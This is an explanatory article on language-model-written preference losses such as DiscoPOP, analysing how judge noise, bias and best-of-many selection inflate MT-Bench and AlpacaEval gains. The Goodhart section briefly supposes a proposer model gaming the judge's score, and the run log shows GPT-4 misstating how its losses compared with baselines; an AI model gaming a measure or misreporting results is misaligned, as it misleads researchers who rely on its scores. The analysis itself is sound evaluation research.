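# Language-model judges as the score in automated preference-loss discovery: bias, selection and held-out results

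## How does a discovery loop use a judge to score a new loss?

Preference training is one of the last stages in building a chatbot, after a developer has trained a language model on a large body of text and then on examples of good answers to instructions. It uses comparisons, each consisting of two answers to the same prompt and a mark on the one that a person or another model preferred. A loss function turns each comparison into a number, and training adjusts the model to lower that number. Researchers used to write these functions by hand. In 2024 a group of researchers had a language model write them instead. It wrote a loss as a few lines of code, received a score for the model trained with that loss, and then wrote another.

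Chatbot answers are open-ended, so no answer key exists, and human graders are slow. The usual substitute is a judge, a second language model that grades the trained model's answers. In a discovery loop, that grade determines which losses survive and guides the next proposal. A loss can win because it trains better models or because its models happen to suit the judge, and the grade alone is not enough to tell which. *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models* (Lu, Holt and colleagues, 2024) documents the search that produced a loss named DiscoPOP in unusual detail, including the prompt, the code of the winning losses and the log of a run.

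### Preference pairs and the DPO loss

A preference pair consists of a prompt and two answers, the chosen one and the rejected one. Training starts from a reference model, normally the version that has already learned to follow instructions, and a frozen copy of it stays on hand for comparison. For any answer, one can compute the probability that either model would produce exactly that text. Write π for the model in training and π_ref for the reference model. The log-ratio difference, ρ, is then

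ρ = [log π(chosen) − log π_ref(chosen)] − [log π(rejected) − log π_ref(rejected)]

ρ measures how much more the probability of the chosen answer has risen during training than that of the rejected one. At the start, the two models are identical, so ρ is zero for every pair.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the standard loss built on ρ, known as DPO. The paper starts from an older two-stage method, which fits a reward model to the comparisons and then uses reinforcement learning to train the language model to maximize reward minus a penalty for drifting away from the reference model. A constant, β, sets the size of the penalty. The best model under this objective gives each answer its reference probability multiplied by exp(reward/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives β times the logarithm of the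 ratio of the best model's probability to the reference model's, plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. Subtracting the rejected answer's reward from the chosen answer's cancels the constant and leaves βρ.

The remaining ingredient is an assumption about raters, the Bradley–Terry model: the probability that a rater prefers one answer to another is the logistic function of the difference in reward. A model with a given ρ therefore predicts that the rater picks the chosen answer with probability 1/(1 + exp(−βρ)). The DPO loss is the negative logarithm of that prediction:

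DPO loss = log(1 + exp(−βρ))

Minimising it requires neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning.

Suppose the reference model gives the chosen answer a log-probability of −120 and the rejected answer −115. (Long answers have large negative log-probabilities because every word subtracts a little.) After some training, the figures are −110 and −125. The chosen answer has gained 10 and the rejected answer has lost 10, so ρ = 20. With β = 0.05, βρ = 1 and the loss is about 0.31, down from log 2, or 0.69, before training, when ρ was 0. If the model had moved equally far the wrong way, to ρ = −20, the loss would be 1.31. The weight that training gives each pair also shrinks as ρ rises, from 0.73 at ρ = −20 to 0.5 at zero and 0.27 at ρ = 20, so pairs that the model already orders correctly affect training less. Rafailov and colleagues found that a naive version without this weighting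 could make the model degenerate.

### One function to replace

A preference loss does not have to use the logistic curve. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Generalized Preference Optimization* that predicting which answer a rater prefers is a binary classification problem, for which statisticians already have many losses. Applying any of these losses to βρ gives a preference loss. The hinge loss, used in support vector machines, gives SLiC, and the squared loss gives IPO. The exponential loss, used in AdaBoost, had no counterpart in preference training when they wrote.

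| Loss | Function of βρ | βρ = −1 | βρ = 0 | βρ = 1 | βρ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (DPO) | log(1 + exp(−βρ)) | 1.31 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| Hinge (SLiC) | max(0, 1 − βρ) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Squared (IPO) | (βρ − 1)² | 4 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Exponential | exp(−βρ) | 2.72 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.05 |

The last column shows how the curves differ once a pair has moved far in the right direction. The logistic and exponential losses are still falling slowly, so training keeps pushing the pair further. The hinge loss is flat, so training stops moving the pair. The squared loss has climbed back to 4, so training pulls the model back towards the reference. Tang and colleagues showed that this tail controls how far a model drifts from its reference. They also require every candidate's curve to slope downwards at ρ = 0, so that its minimum lies at some positive ρ and training pushes the pair the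 right way.

In their own experiments, the different curves performed about equally well when each used its own best β. So in a search that holds β fixed, a new loss can win because it suits that value, even if its shape is no better.

### The loop, step by step

Lu and colleagues did hold β fixed, at 0.05, along with everything else in preference training except the loss.

The loop began with a prompt telling GPT-4, OpenAI's model, that it was a machine-learning researcher testing loss functions. The prompt contained the code of four hand-designed losses with their scores, including 7.8875 for DPO, 7.88125 for the hinge loss and 7.84 for the squared loss. GPT-4 had to reply with a line of reasoning, a name and a Python function. For each pair of answers, the function receives four numbers, the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers under the model being trained and the reference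 model, and must return one loss value. The prompt described the score only as "fitness" on a downstream task, which GPT-4 was to maximise. Sakana AI, where two of the paper's authors worked, reported that Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3 could also write suitable losses, but the team chose GPT-4 to see what a frontier model of the day could do.

Before any training, the loop ran unit tests on the code. These caught errors such as returning one average for the whole batch instead of one value per pair. When a test failed, GPT-4 received the error message and tried again.

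A loss that passed the tests went into a training run. Training started from an instruction-tuned 7-billion-parameter version of Gemma, Google's family of open models, and used Argilla DPO Mix 7K, a public set of roughly 7,000 preference pairs. Each run made two passes over the data with the same learning rate and took about 30 minutes on eight Nvidia A100 processors. Each processor handled two pairs at a time and accumulated gradients over eight such steps before each update, so an update used 128 pairs and a whole run had little more than a hundred updates. These short runs made the search practical, since training a hundred candidates takes about 400 processor-hours.

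The trained model then answered the questions in MT-Bench, the benchmark from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023). MT-Bench has 80 questions, each with a follow-up, in eight categories that include writing, roleplay, maths and coding. GPT-4, now acting as the judge, graded the answers on a scale up to 10, and the score is the average of the first-turn and second-turn grades. Two turns for each of 80 questions make 160 grades, which fits the published figures. DPO's 7.8875, for example, is 1,262 points divided by 160. The sample MT-Bench command in Sakana AI's code release for the paper requests one round of answers per model.

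"Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena" reports that strong judge models agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as human experts agreed with each other. The preferences came from 58 experts and thousands of crowd users, who compared quite different chatbots. The models in a loss search share a starting point, a dataset and a training recipe, so the differences a judge has to detect are presumably much finer.

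In the last step, the GPT-4 proposer received the average grade as feedback, along with a request for the next loss. It did not receive sample answers, a breakdown by category or an explanation of the grades.

Lu and colleagues printed the log of one run, which shows how the proposer, GPT-4, used the judge's scores. Four of the 18 proposals failed the unit tests. Of the fourteen that reached training, thirteen scored below DPO, one as low as 6.425. The exception, at 7.941, was PADLL, which is DPO scaled by 0.9 with the loss halved again for pairs with negative ρ. GPT-4 sometimes misread its feedback. After its first loss scored 7.709, it wrote that this loss had outperformed the hinge and squared losses, which had scored 7.881 and 7.84. Two proposals later, it claimed a slight gain over DPO for a loss that had scored 7.738. In this run, at least, the improvement seems to have come more from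 keeping the best of many attempts than from careful learning from the scores.

### What the search found

After about 100 candidates Lu and colleagues published seven discovered losses beside the hand-designed ones. The table gives their MT-Bench scores.

| Loss | Origin | What it does | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | hand-designed | logistic loss | 7.888 |
| DPO, Hugging Face's official model | hand-designed | the same logistic loss | 7.810 |
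| SLiC | hand-designed | hinge loss | 7.881 |
| KTO (pairwise) | hand-designed | loss modelled on prospect theory | 7.603 |
| DBAQL | discovered | mix of logistic and exponential, weighted by how much ρ varies in the batch | 7.978 |
| AQL | discovered | mix of logistic and hinge, with more hinge as ρ grows | 7.953 |
| PADLL | discovered | 0.9 × logistic, halved where ρ is negative | 7.941 |
| AQFL | discovered | mix of logistic and hinge, weighted by the distance of ρ from a batch-dependent point | 7.931 |
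| CELL | discovered | half logistic, half exponential | 7.925 |
| LRML (DiscoPOP) | discovered | logistic for negative ρ, exponential for positive ρ | 7.916 |
| PFL | discovered | half the logistic loss where the model already finds the chosen answer more probable, twice the hinge loss elsewhere | 7.900 |

All seven scored slightly higher than DPO. DBAQL, the best of them, led by about 14 points in total across 160 graded answers, and DiscoPOP led by less than five.

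DiscoPOP came sixth of the seven. Lu and colleagues gave it the special name, short for discovered preference optimization, because of its unusual shape and its results in further tests. With σ for the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), and a constant τ = 0.05, the loss is

DiscoPOP loss = (1 − σ(βρ/τ)) · log(1 + exp(−βρ)) + σ(βρ/τ) · exp(−βρ)

Since β and τ were both 0.05 during the search, the mixing weight was σ(ρ). As ρ increases over a few units around zero, the formula shifts from the logistic curve to the exponential one. The exponential curve is higher near zero (1 against 0.69), so the shift creates a bump, where the loss rises from 0.786 at ρ = −2.37 to 0.878 at ρ = 1.44. (Lu and colleagues label these positions as values of βρ, but the formula gives these two losses only if the positions are values of ρ at β = 0.05.) Every pair begins at ρ = 0, where the loss increases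 with ρ, so training initially pushes the model slightly towards the rejected answer.

DiscoPOP thus fails the requirement that Tang and colleagues set for a valid loss. Lu and colleagues suggested that the bump might work as a kind of curriculum or add useful randomness to training. That may be true, but only measured results can support a loss that fails the theoretical requirement, so the quality of the measurement matters a great deal.

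### A second benchmark with a judge

DiscoPOP also scored above DPO on AlpacaEval 2.0, one of the further tests. In this test the judge, GPT-4 Turbo, compares two answers to a single instruction, one from the trained model and one from a baseline model, and picks the better one instead of grading them. The trained model's win rate is the share of more than 800 instructions on which the judge picks its answer. Lu and colleagues used two baselines, GPT-4 and the reference model.

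Judges tend to favour longer answers, so a developer could raise a win rate by making a model more verbose. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) introduced a correction. According to *RainbowPO* (2024), AlpacaEval fits a logistic regression that predicts the judge's choice from the instruction, the model, and the difference in length between the two answers. It then averages the predictions with the effect of length removed, to estimate what the win rate would be if the model's answers were as long as the baseline's. The correction raised the AlpacaEval leaderboard's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote between chatbots, from 0.93 to 0.98.

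*Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) describes a weakness in the length-controlled win rate. A regression can estimate the effect of length only if a model writes both long and short answers. If nearly all its answers are longer than the baseline's, the length-controlled win rate is an extrapolation, and AlpacaEval does not check for this.

### After 2024

The paper appeared in June 2024 and at the NeurIPS conference later that year. Its models are old, but the cycle of proposing, checking, training and scoring has become routine, and researchers now use it in other fields. In *AutoPref* (2026), a language model writes preference losses for neural networks that solve routing and scheduling problems, and the cost of the solution is the score. *EvoRank* (2026) applies a similar loop to ranking systems. Its researchers advise other teams to measure the noise of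 their evaluation before starting the loop, and to use a held-out audit to decide which gains count.

### Goodhart effects, and two questions

Selecting on a score changes how well it measures quality. Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart said that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. Keith Hoskin later reformulated the remark and Marilyn Strathern popularised it, according to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025). The familiar version is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

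*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect more exactly: optimisation causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. In the loss search, the goal is the quality of the models that a loss produces, and the proxy is the MT-Bench score. The paper distinguishes four mechanisms, each with a counterpart in the loop.

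Regressional Goodhart requires only noise in the score. The score can be written as M = G + ξ, where G is true quality and ξ is random error. A candidate with a very high M probably has both a high G and a large positive ξ, so its true quality tends to fall short of its score. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. Height correlates with ability, but the tallest candidate is seldom the best player. Any imperfect measure has this problem, and its severity depends on how the errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the same equation and finds that normally distributed errors produce only a very weak effect. The effect is far worse when the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the distribution of true quality, because a higher score among the top scorers then goes with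 lower quality.

Extremal Goodhart happens when selection reaches a region where the earlier relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. People have checked judges against human opinion on the answers of ordinary chatbots. If an unusual loss trains a model into unusual habits, those checks don't cover the judge's grades for that model.

Causal Goodhart happens when a method optimizes something that correlates with the goal but doesn't cause it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) uses answer length as an example. Informative answers may be both longer and better, so length and quality correlate in the data. A training method that only lengthens answers then raises the grade without improving quality.

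The adversarial variant of Goodhart's law requires an agent that games the measure to serve its own goals. In a discovery loop, the most likely such agent is the proposer, which is told to maximise the score. GPT-4, the proposer in 2024, could write only a function of four log-probabilities and had no access to the judge or its questions, so it had little room to cheat deliberately.

In a discovery loop, the four variants of Goodhart's law involve two problems with the judge's score, noise and bias. Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. A lucky score drops when someone trains another model with the same loss and has the judge grade it, so repetition can reveal the luck. The other three variants come from bias, which repetition doesn't reveal. For example, a judge that overrates long answers will overrate them on every run. Detecting bias requires a different measure, such as human ratings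 or a task whose result a program can check.

The MT-Bench table includes two models trained with the same DPO loss, and their scores differ by 0.078. The best discovered loss leads DPO by 0.090, so some of that lead may be noise.

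## How much does a score change when the loss stays the same?

DBAQL's lead of 0.090 over DPO, about 14 grade points in total, would disappear if GPT-4 had taken one point off one in eleven of DBAQL's answers. Whether 14 points is a lot depends on the noise floor, which is how much the score changes when another model is trained with the same loss and graded. Lu and colleagues trained one model per candidate loss and reported the MT-Bench scores without error bars. But their paper contains a few accidental repeats, and other researchers have since measured parts of the noise directly.

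### Four sources of noise

Four things can change an MT-Bench score while the loss stays the same. Training uses the preference pairs in random order, and a different order produces a slightly different model. The model generates text partly at random, so it rarely produces the same long answer twice. The judge may give the same answer a 7 one time and an 8 the next. Finally, the 80 questions are a small sample of what people might ask, and a different 80 would produce a different average.

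Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, shows how to combine most of these. He treats the questions as a random draw from a much larger pool. Each question's score is x + ε, where x is the model's average score on that question and ε is the random error of a single attempt. The variance of the benchmark score over n questions is then the variance of x plus the average variance of ε, all divided by n. On a judged benchmark, ε has one part from the answer and one from the judge. Miller's formula describes a single finished model, so a discovery loop needs a further term for the training run:

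Var(score) = T + (Q + A + J)/n

T is the variance from the training run, Q from the choice of questions, A from the sampling of answers and J from the judge. T is outside the brackets because a lucky run can improve a model's answers to every question. A longer benchmark reduces the other three terms but not T.

Answering and grading each question K times divides A and J by K. In one of Miller's examples, with right-or-wrong scoring and questions of evenly spread difficulty, two attempts per question cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half. More attempts can never cut it by more than two thirds, because they don't reduce Q. Miller advises against trying to reduce the variance by setting the model's temperature to zero, which makes it always write its most likely answer. On a true/false test where the model's chance of being right varies evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, a model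 at temperature zero always gets a question right if its chance was above one half and always gets it wrong otherwise. This removes the random error but triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4.

Q matters less than the other terms when ranking losses. Every candidate in the search answered the same 80 questions, so a question's difficulty largely cancels when one score is subtracted from another. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) compares models in pairs this way and finds that the noise from rerunning them is typically larger than the noise from the choice of questions.

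### DPO, trained and graded more than once

Besides the two DPO models in the MT-Bench results, the published run log contains a near-copy of DPO. GPT-4's first proposal was DPO with a margin of 0.1, which is subtracted from ρ before the DPO formula is applied. Since β is 0.05, this moves the input to the logistic function by only 0.005, and the weight that training gives a pair changes by half a percent at most. A later proposal, with "decaying weights", is also close to DPO. It was meant to favour recent samples, but the code weights pairs by their position in the batch. With two pairs per processor, the weights are 0.47 and 0.53. The loss is also about half as large, which should matter little because the AdamW optimiser scales its updates relative to the usual size of the gradients.

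| Model | Difference from the DPO loss | MT-Bench score | Sum of 160 grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, from the search team | none | 7.888 | 1,262 |
| DPO, from Hugging Face | none | 7.810 | about 1,250 |
| DPO with a margin | 0.1 subtracted from ρ | 7.709 | 1,233.5 |
| "Decaying weights" | slightly unequal weights within a batch | 7.872 | 1,259.5 |

The first three scores have a standard deviation of 0.089, about the same as the best discovered gain. Lu and colleagues did not calculate this standard deviation, but it comes only from their published scores. If the noise has this standard deviation and is normally distributed, the scores of two DPO models would differ by more than 0.090 almost half the time. The margin model finished 28.5 points below DPO, twice as far as DBAQL finished above DPO. SLiC, a different loss, scored only one grade point below DPO.

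With only three scores, however, a 95% interval for the true standard deviation runs from about 0.05 to 0.56 under the same normal assumption. Adding the decaying-weights model lowers the estimated standard deviation to 0.081. Hugging Face trained its model separately, perhaps with different software versions, and GPT-4 may have graded it at another time. The timing could matter a good deal because hosted judges change. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay grading, reports that scores shifted by up to 13% of the scale between successive versions of a judge in the same family, which is more than one point on a ten-point scale.

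Another two scores in the log differ by much more. PADLL scored 7.941, and the next proposal, PADLL with a margin of 0.2, scored 7.613, which is 52.5 points lower. The two losses treat a preference pair very differently only when its ρ lies between 0 and 0.2. They are less close to being the same loss than the DPO repeats are, because every preference pair starts at ρ = 0 and so falls into that range at the beginning of training. GPT-4 concluded that the margin had been too harsh on nearly correct pairs, but the drop may have been partly luck. Earlier, it had taken the 7.872 for decaying weights as a hint that recent samples deserve more weight, and its next proposal was PADLL. Its feedback did not show how much of a score was noise.

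MT-Bench can still separate losses when the gap is large. *SGDPO* (2025), which proposes another variant of DPO, reports 7.48 for its best setting and 6.85 for DPO, a gap of about 100 grade points. It also counts 7.48 as an improvement on the 7.44 of an earlier setting. That gap is only about six grade points, which is not evidence of an improvement if the noise is similar to that among the DPO models above.

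### How much comes from the judge?

The judge's own inconsistency is the easiest part to measure, since it only requires grading the same answers again. *Rating Roulette* (2025) tested several judges this way, running each three times on MT-Bench. The most consistent, Qwen 3, gave the same judgement all three times in only 61.3% of cases. Its Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was 0.563, well below the usual threshold of 0.8. The judges were less consistent on MT-Bench than on two summarization benchmarks.

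*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) used two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, to grade each answer 50 times. Over 29 questions, differences between questions made up 55.3% of the variance in the grades, and the judges' inconsistency made up the other 44.7%. If the same share holds on MT-Bench and the grades there have a standard deviation of 2 points, the judge's noise would be about 1.3 points on a single grade. On the average of 160 grades it would be 0.11, which is still more than DBAQL's lead. Both assumptions are rough, and the GPT-4 of 2024 may have been more consistent than these two small models.

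Averaging over many answers removes most of this noise. *ListQA* (2026), a benchmark of factual questions whose answers are lists, had its judge grade 9,045 answers five times for each of three models. Between 10% and 14% of the answers did not get the same score every time, yet no model's average moved by more than 0.0017 on a scale from 0 to 1. With only 160 answers, the same inconsistency would move the average about 7.5 times as far, or up to 0.13 on a ten-point scale. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, used samples closer to that size. GPT-4o Mini graded 200 items per task ten times, and the resulting uncertainty made the order of models with neighbouring ranks unclear, but strong models could still be distinguished from weak ones.

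When a loop uses the judge to choose a winner, small inconsistencies in its scores can change the choice. *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (2026) covers a system that uses a judge's score to guide repeated revisions of a table transcription. The judge scored eight versions of each of 39 tables three times. All three scores agreed for 68.6% of the versions, and the median difference was zero. But the same version or versions scored highest all three times for only 16 of the 39 tables.

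One score in the log of the 2024 search, 7.60063, cannot be an average of 160 whole or half grades, but it exactly fits an average of 159. One grade was evidently missing, perhaps because GPT-4's reply contained no readable number. Leaving out one grade can change the average by a few hundredths at most.

### How much comes from the answers and the training run?

Having the same trained model answer the questions again isolates the effect of sampling. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) does this five times on mathematics benchmarks. The standard deviation of the DPO models' scores ranged from 0.2 to 5.7 percentage points, depending on the benchmark.

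Variation from the training run takes the most compute to measure, since each data point requires training a new model. *Signal and Noise* (2025) defines seed noise as the standard deviation of final scores over runs that differ only in their random seed. For very large models, it recommends saving compute by using the spread of scores over the last few checkpoints of a single run instead. A loss search has little need for this substitute, because each of its training runs takes half an hour.

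In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) tested models trained with preference losses on 1,319 school-level maths problems with exact answers, and had them always write their most likely answer. Because this involves no judge and no random sampling, the variation between seeds comes almost entirely from training. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with DPO, three seeds gave a mean of 49.08% and a standard deviation of 0.61 points. In another experiment at the same size, five seeds gave a mean of 49.76% and a standard deviation of 2.27 points, nearly four times as large. Estimates of noise from so few runs are very uncertain, and this also applies to the three DPO scores from MT-Bench. None of the other 19 losses that Li compared with DPO beat it by a statistically significant margin.

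Li also found that seeds can fail without anyone noticing. In the first version of the experiments, the seed never reached the part of PyTorch that shuffles the data across processors, so every repeat produced the same model, which looks like perfect reliability. Li fixed the fault and reran models of two sizes. The published results still list a spread of 0.0 for DPO at the other two sizes, probably because of the original fault.

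In other recent studies, the spread between runs with different seeds varies widely. *MAPES* (2026) reports standard deviations of 0.4 to 2.9 points, depending on the benchmark, across three seeds of DPO on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026), the spread varied about sixfold across models and training methods, and adding DPO generally made results less sensitive to the seed.

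Some measurements are much more reassuring. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026) reports an average factuality score of 5.032 out of 10 over three seeds of DPO, with a standard error of 0.013. The standard deviation between runs is therefore about 0.02, a quarter of the estimate for MT-Bench. In *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), a new loss beat DPO by 3.9 to 4.6 points, with standard deviations of 0.3 to 0.5 over three seeds. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) reports a gain from DPO of 0.089, about nine times its standard deviation of 0.010 across five seeds.

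Since the noise differs this much between set-ups, only repeated runs in a given set-up can show how large it is there. Even a few repeats help. *Rank-Aware Differentially Private Release of Listwise Preferences for LLM Alignment* (2026) reports an average gain of only 0.82 points, but the new method scored higher with each of three seeds. If two methods were equally good, one or the other would win with all three seeds one time in four, so this is weak evidence that the new method is better. The seven published losses from the 2024 search have only one MT-Bench score each.

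### What 80 questions can detect

Showing that a loss is better in general, and not just on the MT-Bench questions, also requires accounting for the choice of questions. The two grades from one MT-Bench conversation are probably related. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which treat related questions as a group. On a reading test with many questions per passage, the clustered error was three times the ordinary one. On MT-Bench, clustering can increase the standard error by at most a factor of about 1.4, because each group has only two grades.

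Miller's sample-size formula implies that a comparison needs about 7.85 · s²/δ² independent questions to detect a true difference δ 80% of the time, with a 5% false-alarm rate when the models are equal. Here s is the standard deviation of the difference between two models on a single question. Suppose s is one grade point on MT-Bench, after averaging the two turns. Detecting a lead of 0.090 would then take about 970 questions, twelve times as many as MT-Bench has. With 80 questions, the smallest reliably detectable lead is about 0.31. The value of s is a guess, but 80 questions would be enough only if s were below 0.3, which seems unlikely because GPT-4 mostly gives whole and half points. The calculation also leaves out T, the variance from the training run.

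### What the printed errors leave out

Unlike the MT-Bench scores, the AlpacaEval results come with standard errors, and they include the same two DPO models, so one can check whether the errors are large enough. The last two columns in this table are again arithmetic on the published figures.

| Win rate (%) | DPO, from the search team | DPO, from Hugging Face | Gap | Standard error of the gap |
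|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against GPT-4 | 11.23 ± 0.97 | 11.99 ± 1.00 | −0.76 | 1.39 |
| Against GPT-4, length-controlled | 12.81 ± 0.66 | 14.73 ± 0.71 | −1.92 | 0.97 |
| Against the reference model | 78.72 ± 1.26 | 75.75 ± 1.31 | 2.97 | 1.82 |
| Against the reference model, length-controlled | 63.34 ± 0.30 | 59.88 ± 0.41 | 3.46 | 0.51 |

The search team's DPO model did better against the reference model, but Hugging Face's did better against GPT-4. In the last row, the gap is almost seven times its standard error. A reader relying on the printed errors would conclude that the two models came from losses of clearly different quality, although the loss was the same. The gap is also nearly twice DiscoPOP's 1.84-point lead over DPO on that measure.

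The standard errors are too small partly because each model comes from only one training run, so they leave out the variation between runs. AlpacaEval computes them from the spread of results over its 841 instructions, which for the plain win rate covers the choice of instructions and the randomness of each answer and verdict.

The length-controlled errors seem to cover even less, because the regression's predictions vary less between instructions than the actual verdicts do. In the summarisation test in the same paper, Lu and colleagues had no measure of difficulty for the 694 posts, so they left that term out of the regression. Once length is also held equal, nothing else in the regression differs between posts, so it should predict the same probability for all of them. The printed error is indeed zero, with DPO's length-controlled win rate against human-preferred summaries given as 82.82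 ± 0.00, although its plain win rate on the same posts is 88.27 ± 1.07.

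## How much does picking the best of many candidates inflate its score?

An accurate standard error describes the uncertainty in a loss's score only if the loss was picked before anyone saw that score. DBAQL tops the published results because it scored highest of about a hundred losses. The highest of many noisy scores is usually too high, even if none of the scores is biased. This effect is called the winner's curse, after auctions in which the bidder who most overestimates the value of an oil field tends to win it.

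### The best of N equal candidates

Suppose that a search tries N losses, that all of them train equally good models, and that each score is the true quality plus an independent random error with standard deviation σ. Let F(x) be the probability that a single score falls below x. The probability that all N scores fall below x is F(x)^N, which is smaller than F(x) wherever F(x) lies strictly between 0 and 1. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, an audit of the Chatbot Arena site, use this fact to work out how far the best score should exceed a typical one:

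expected best score − expected single score = ∫ [F(x) − F(x)^N] dx

With two or more candidates, the expected inflation is positive whenever the scores vary at all, even if the errors aren't normally distributed. If the errors are normal, the expected inflation is their standard deviation σ times a factor that depends only on the number of candidates N.

| Candidates (N) | Expected best score above the mean | Approximation σ√(2 ln N) | On MT-Bench, if σ = 0.09 |
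|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56σ | 1.18σ | 0.05 |
| 10 | 1.54σ | 2.15σ | 0.14 |
| 27 | 2.00σ | 2.57σ | 0.18 |
| 50 | 2.25σ | 2.80σ | 0.20 |
| 100 | 2.51σ | 3.03σ | 0.23 |
| 1,000 | 3.24σ | 3.72σ | 0.29 |

The approximation, from an appendix to the audit, is noticeably too high for searches of this size. The last column uses the rough noise estimate from the three DPO scores.

The inflation grows quickly at first and then very slowly as candidates are added. The first ten add 1.54σ, and the next ninety add less than 1σ. In a search of a hundred losses, halving the noise therefore reduces the inflation more than dropping ninety candidates would.

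*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the same effect in business decisions. In one example, three projects each have a true value of zero and an unbiased estimate with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so a manager who picks the top project and believes its estimate will be disappointed on average.

### A hundred retries of plain DPO

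The three DPO scores, including the near-copy with a margin, average 7.80. Training and grading a model with plain DPO a hundred times would give an expected best score of 7.80 + 2.51 × 0.09, or about 8.03, which is higher than DBAQL's 7.978. The expected best of about 25 DPO runs would match DBAQL's score, and the chance that all hundred runs would fall short of it is less than one in ten.

The run log fits the same pattern. PADLL scored 7.941, the best of the fourteen trained losses in the log, and the expected best score from fourteen DPO retries is 7.95.

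This calculation doesn't rule out that a few of the discovered losses are better than DPO. The search's top score was slightly lower than the best score expected from a hundred retries of DPO, presumably because many of the candidates were worse. The top score is therefore no evidence that any candidate was better. It would have to be about 8.10 for a hundred losses no better than DPO to have only a 5% chance of reaching it.

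### When the candidates differ in quality

Candidates in a real search differ in quality. Suppose their true quality G is normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation τ. As in regressional Goodhart, the score is M = G + ξ. The error ξ has standard deviation σ and does not depend on G. The scores then have variance τ² + σ², and the covariance between score and quality is τ². Dividing the covariance by the variance gives the slope of the best prediction of quality from score:

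estimated G = μ + [τ² / (τ² + σ²)] · (M − μ)

The fraction in brackets is the shrinkage factor, the share of a candidate's lead over the average that is likely to be real. The figures below are for the best of a hundred candidates with σ = 0.09.

| Spread of true quality (τ) | Expected lead of the best score over the average | Shrinkage factor | Expected true lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.23 | 0 | 0 |
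| 0.05 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| 0.09 | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.83 | 0.46 |

With τ = 0.05, the winner appears to lead the average candidate by 0.26 but truly leads it by only 0.06. The best of the hundred losses would truly lead by about 0.125, so the search finds about half of the available improvement. Choosing the top scorer is still better than choosing at random.

If the candidates' true scores centre on 7.80 and τ is 0.05, the best estimate of DBAQL's true score is 7.84, not 7.978. The 0.078 gap between the first and last of the seven published losses shrinks to less than 0.02, so the MT-Bench scores give almost no reason to prefer one of these losses over another.

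Smith and Winkler propose shrinking every estimate toward the average before choosing. This doesn't change the order of equally noisy scores, but it can when some candidates have had more runs than others. Suppose one loss scores 0.18 above the average in a single run, while another averages 0.12 above it over five runs. With τ = 0.05 and σ = 0.09, the single run shrinks to 0.04. The average of five runs has a fifth of the noise variance and shrinks only to 0.07, so the loss with the lower raw score is the better choice.

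*On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation* (Cawley and Talbot, 2010) shows that tuning a model's settings against a noisy validation score partly fits the noise. The resulting errors are often as large as the differences between the learning algorithms being compared. Cawley and Talbot argue that low variance in a selection score is at least as important as lack of bias.

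### Where the calculation could mislead

The noise estimate, σ, is the weakest input because it comes from only three DPO scores. It could easily be 0.05 instead of 0.09. The expected best of a hundred DPO retries would then be 7.93, and four of the seven published losses scored higher than that. At a σ of about 0.07, the expected best matches DBAQL's 7.978. One of the three DPO models came from outside the search, so 0.09 may overstate the noise within the search.

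The true quality of the candidates is probably not normally distributed either. In the run log, most scores are fairly close to DPO's, but one is 6.425. A few broken losses like that would make τ look large and the shrinkage look mild, without showing how much the good losses differ from each other. It would be better to estimate τ from the losses near the top, but that is hard when each has a single score.

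The noise may also differ from loss to loss. Among equally good losses, one whose results vary more between training runs is more likely to get the top score. DiscoPOP's initial push in the wrong direction might make its results vary more than DPO's, but one run isn't enough to tell.

Finally, the candidates' errors may not be independent. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) splits each model's error into a part it shares with related models and a part of its own. Only the individual part can make one candidate the winner. If the errors of every pair of candidates have correlation r, the inflation is the figure in the first table multiplied by √(1 − r).

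The correlation should be measured on the score that decides the ranking. For five versions of a small Qwen model, Yang and Chen found a correlation of about 0.90 across all test questions, which would cut the inflation by two thirds. But the ranking used the average of two benchmarks, for which the correlation was only 0.46, and that would cut the inflation by about a quarter. The smaller benchmark had 8.6% of the questions but caused about 91% of the variance in the average. The 0.09 for MT-Bench needs little correction of this kind because the models all answered the same 80 questions, so it already leaves out most of the shared error.

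The whole calculation also covers noise only. Any judge bias is part of G, and shrinkage does not remove it.

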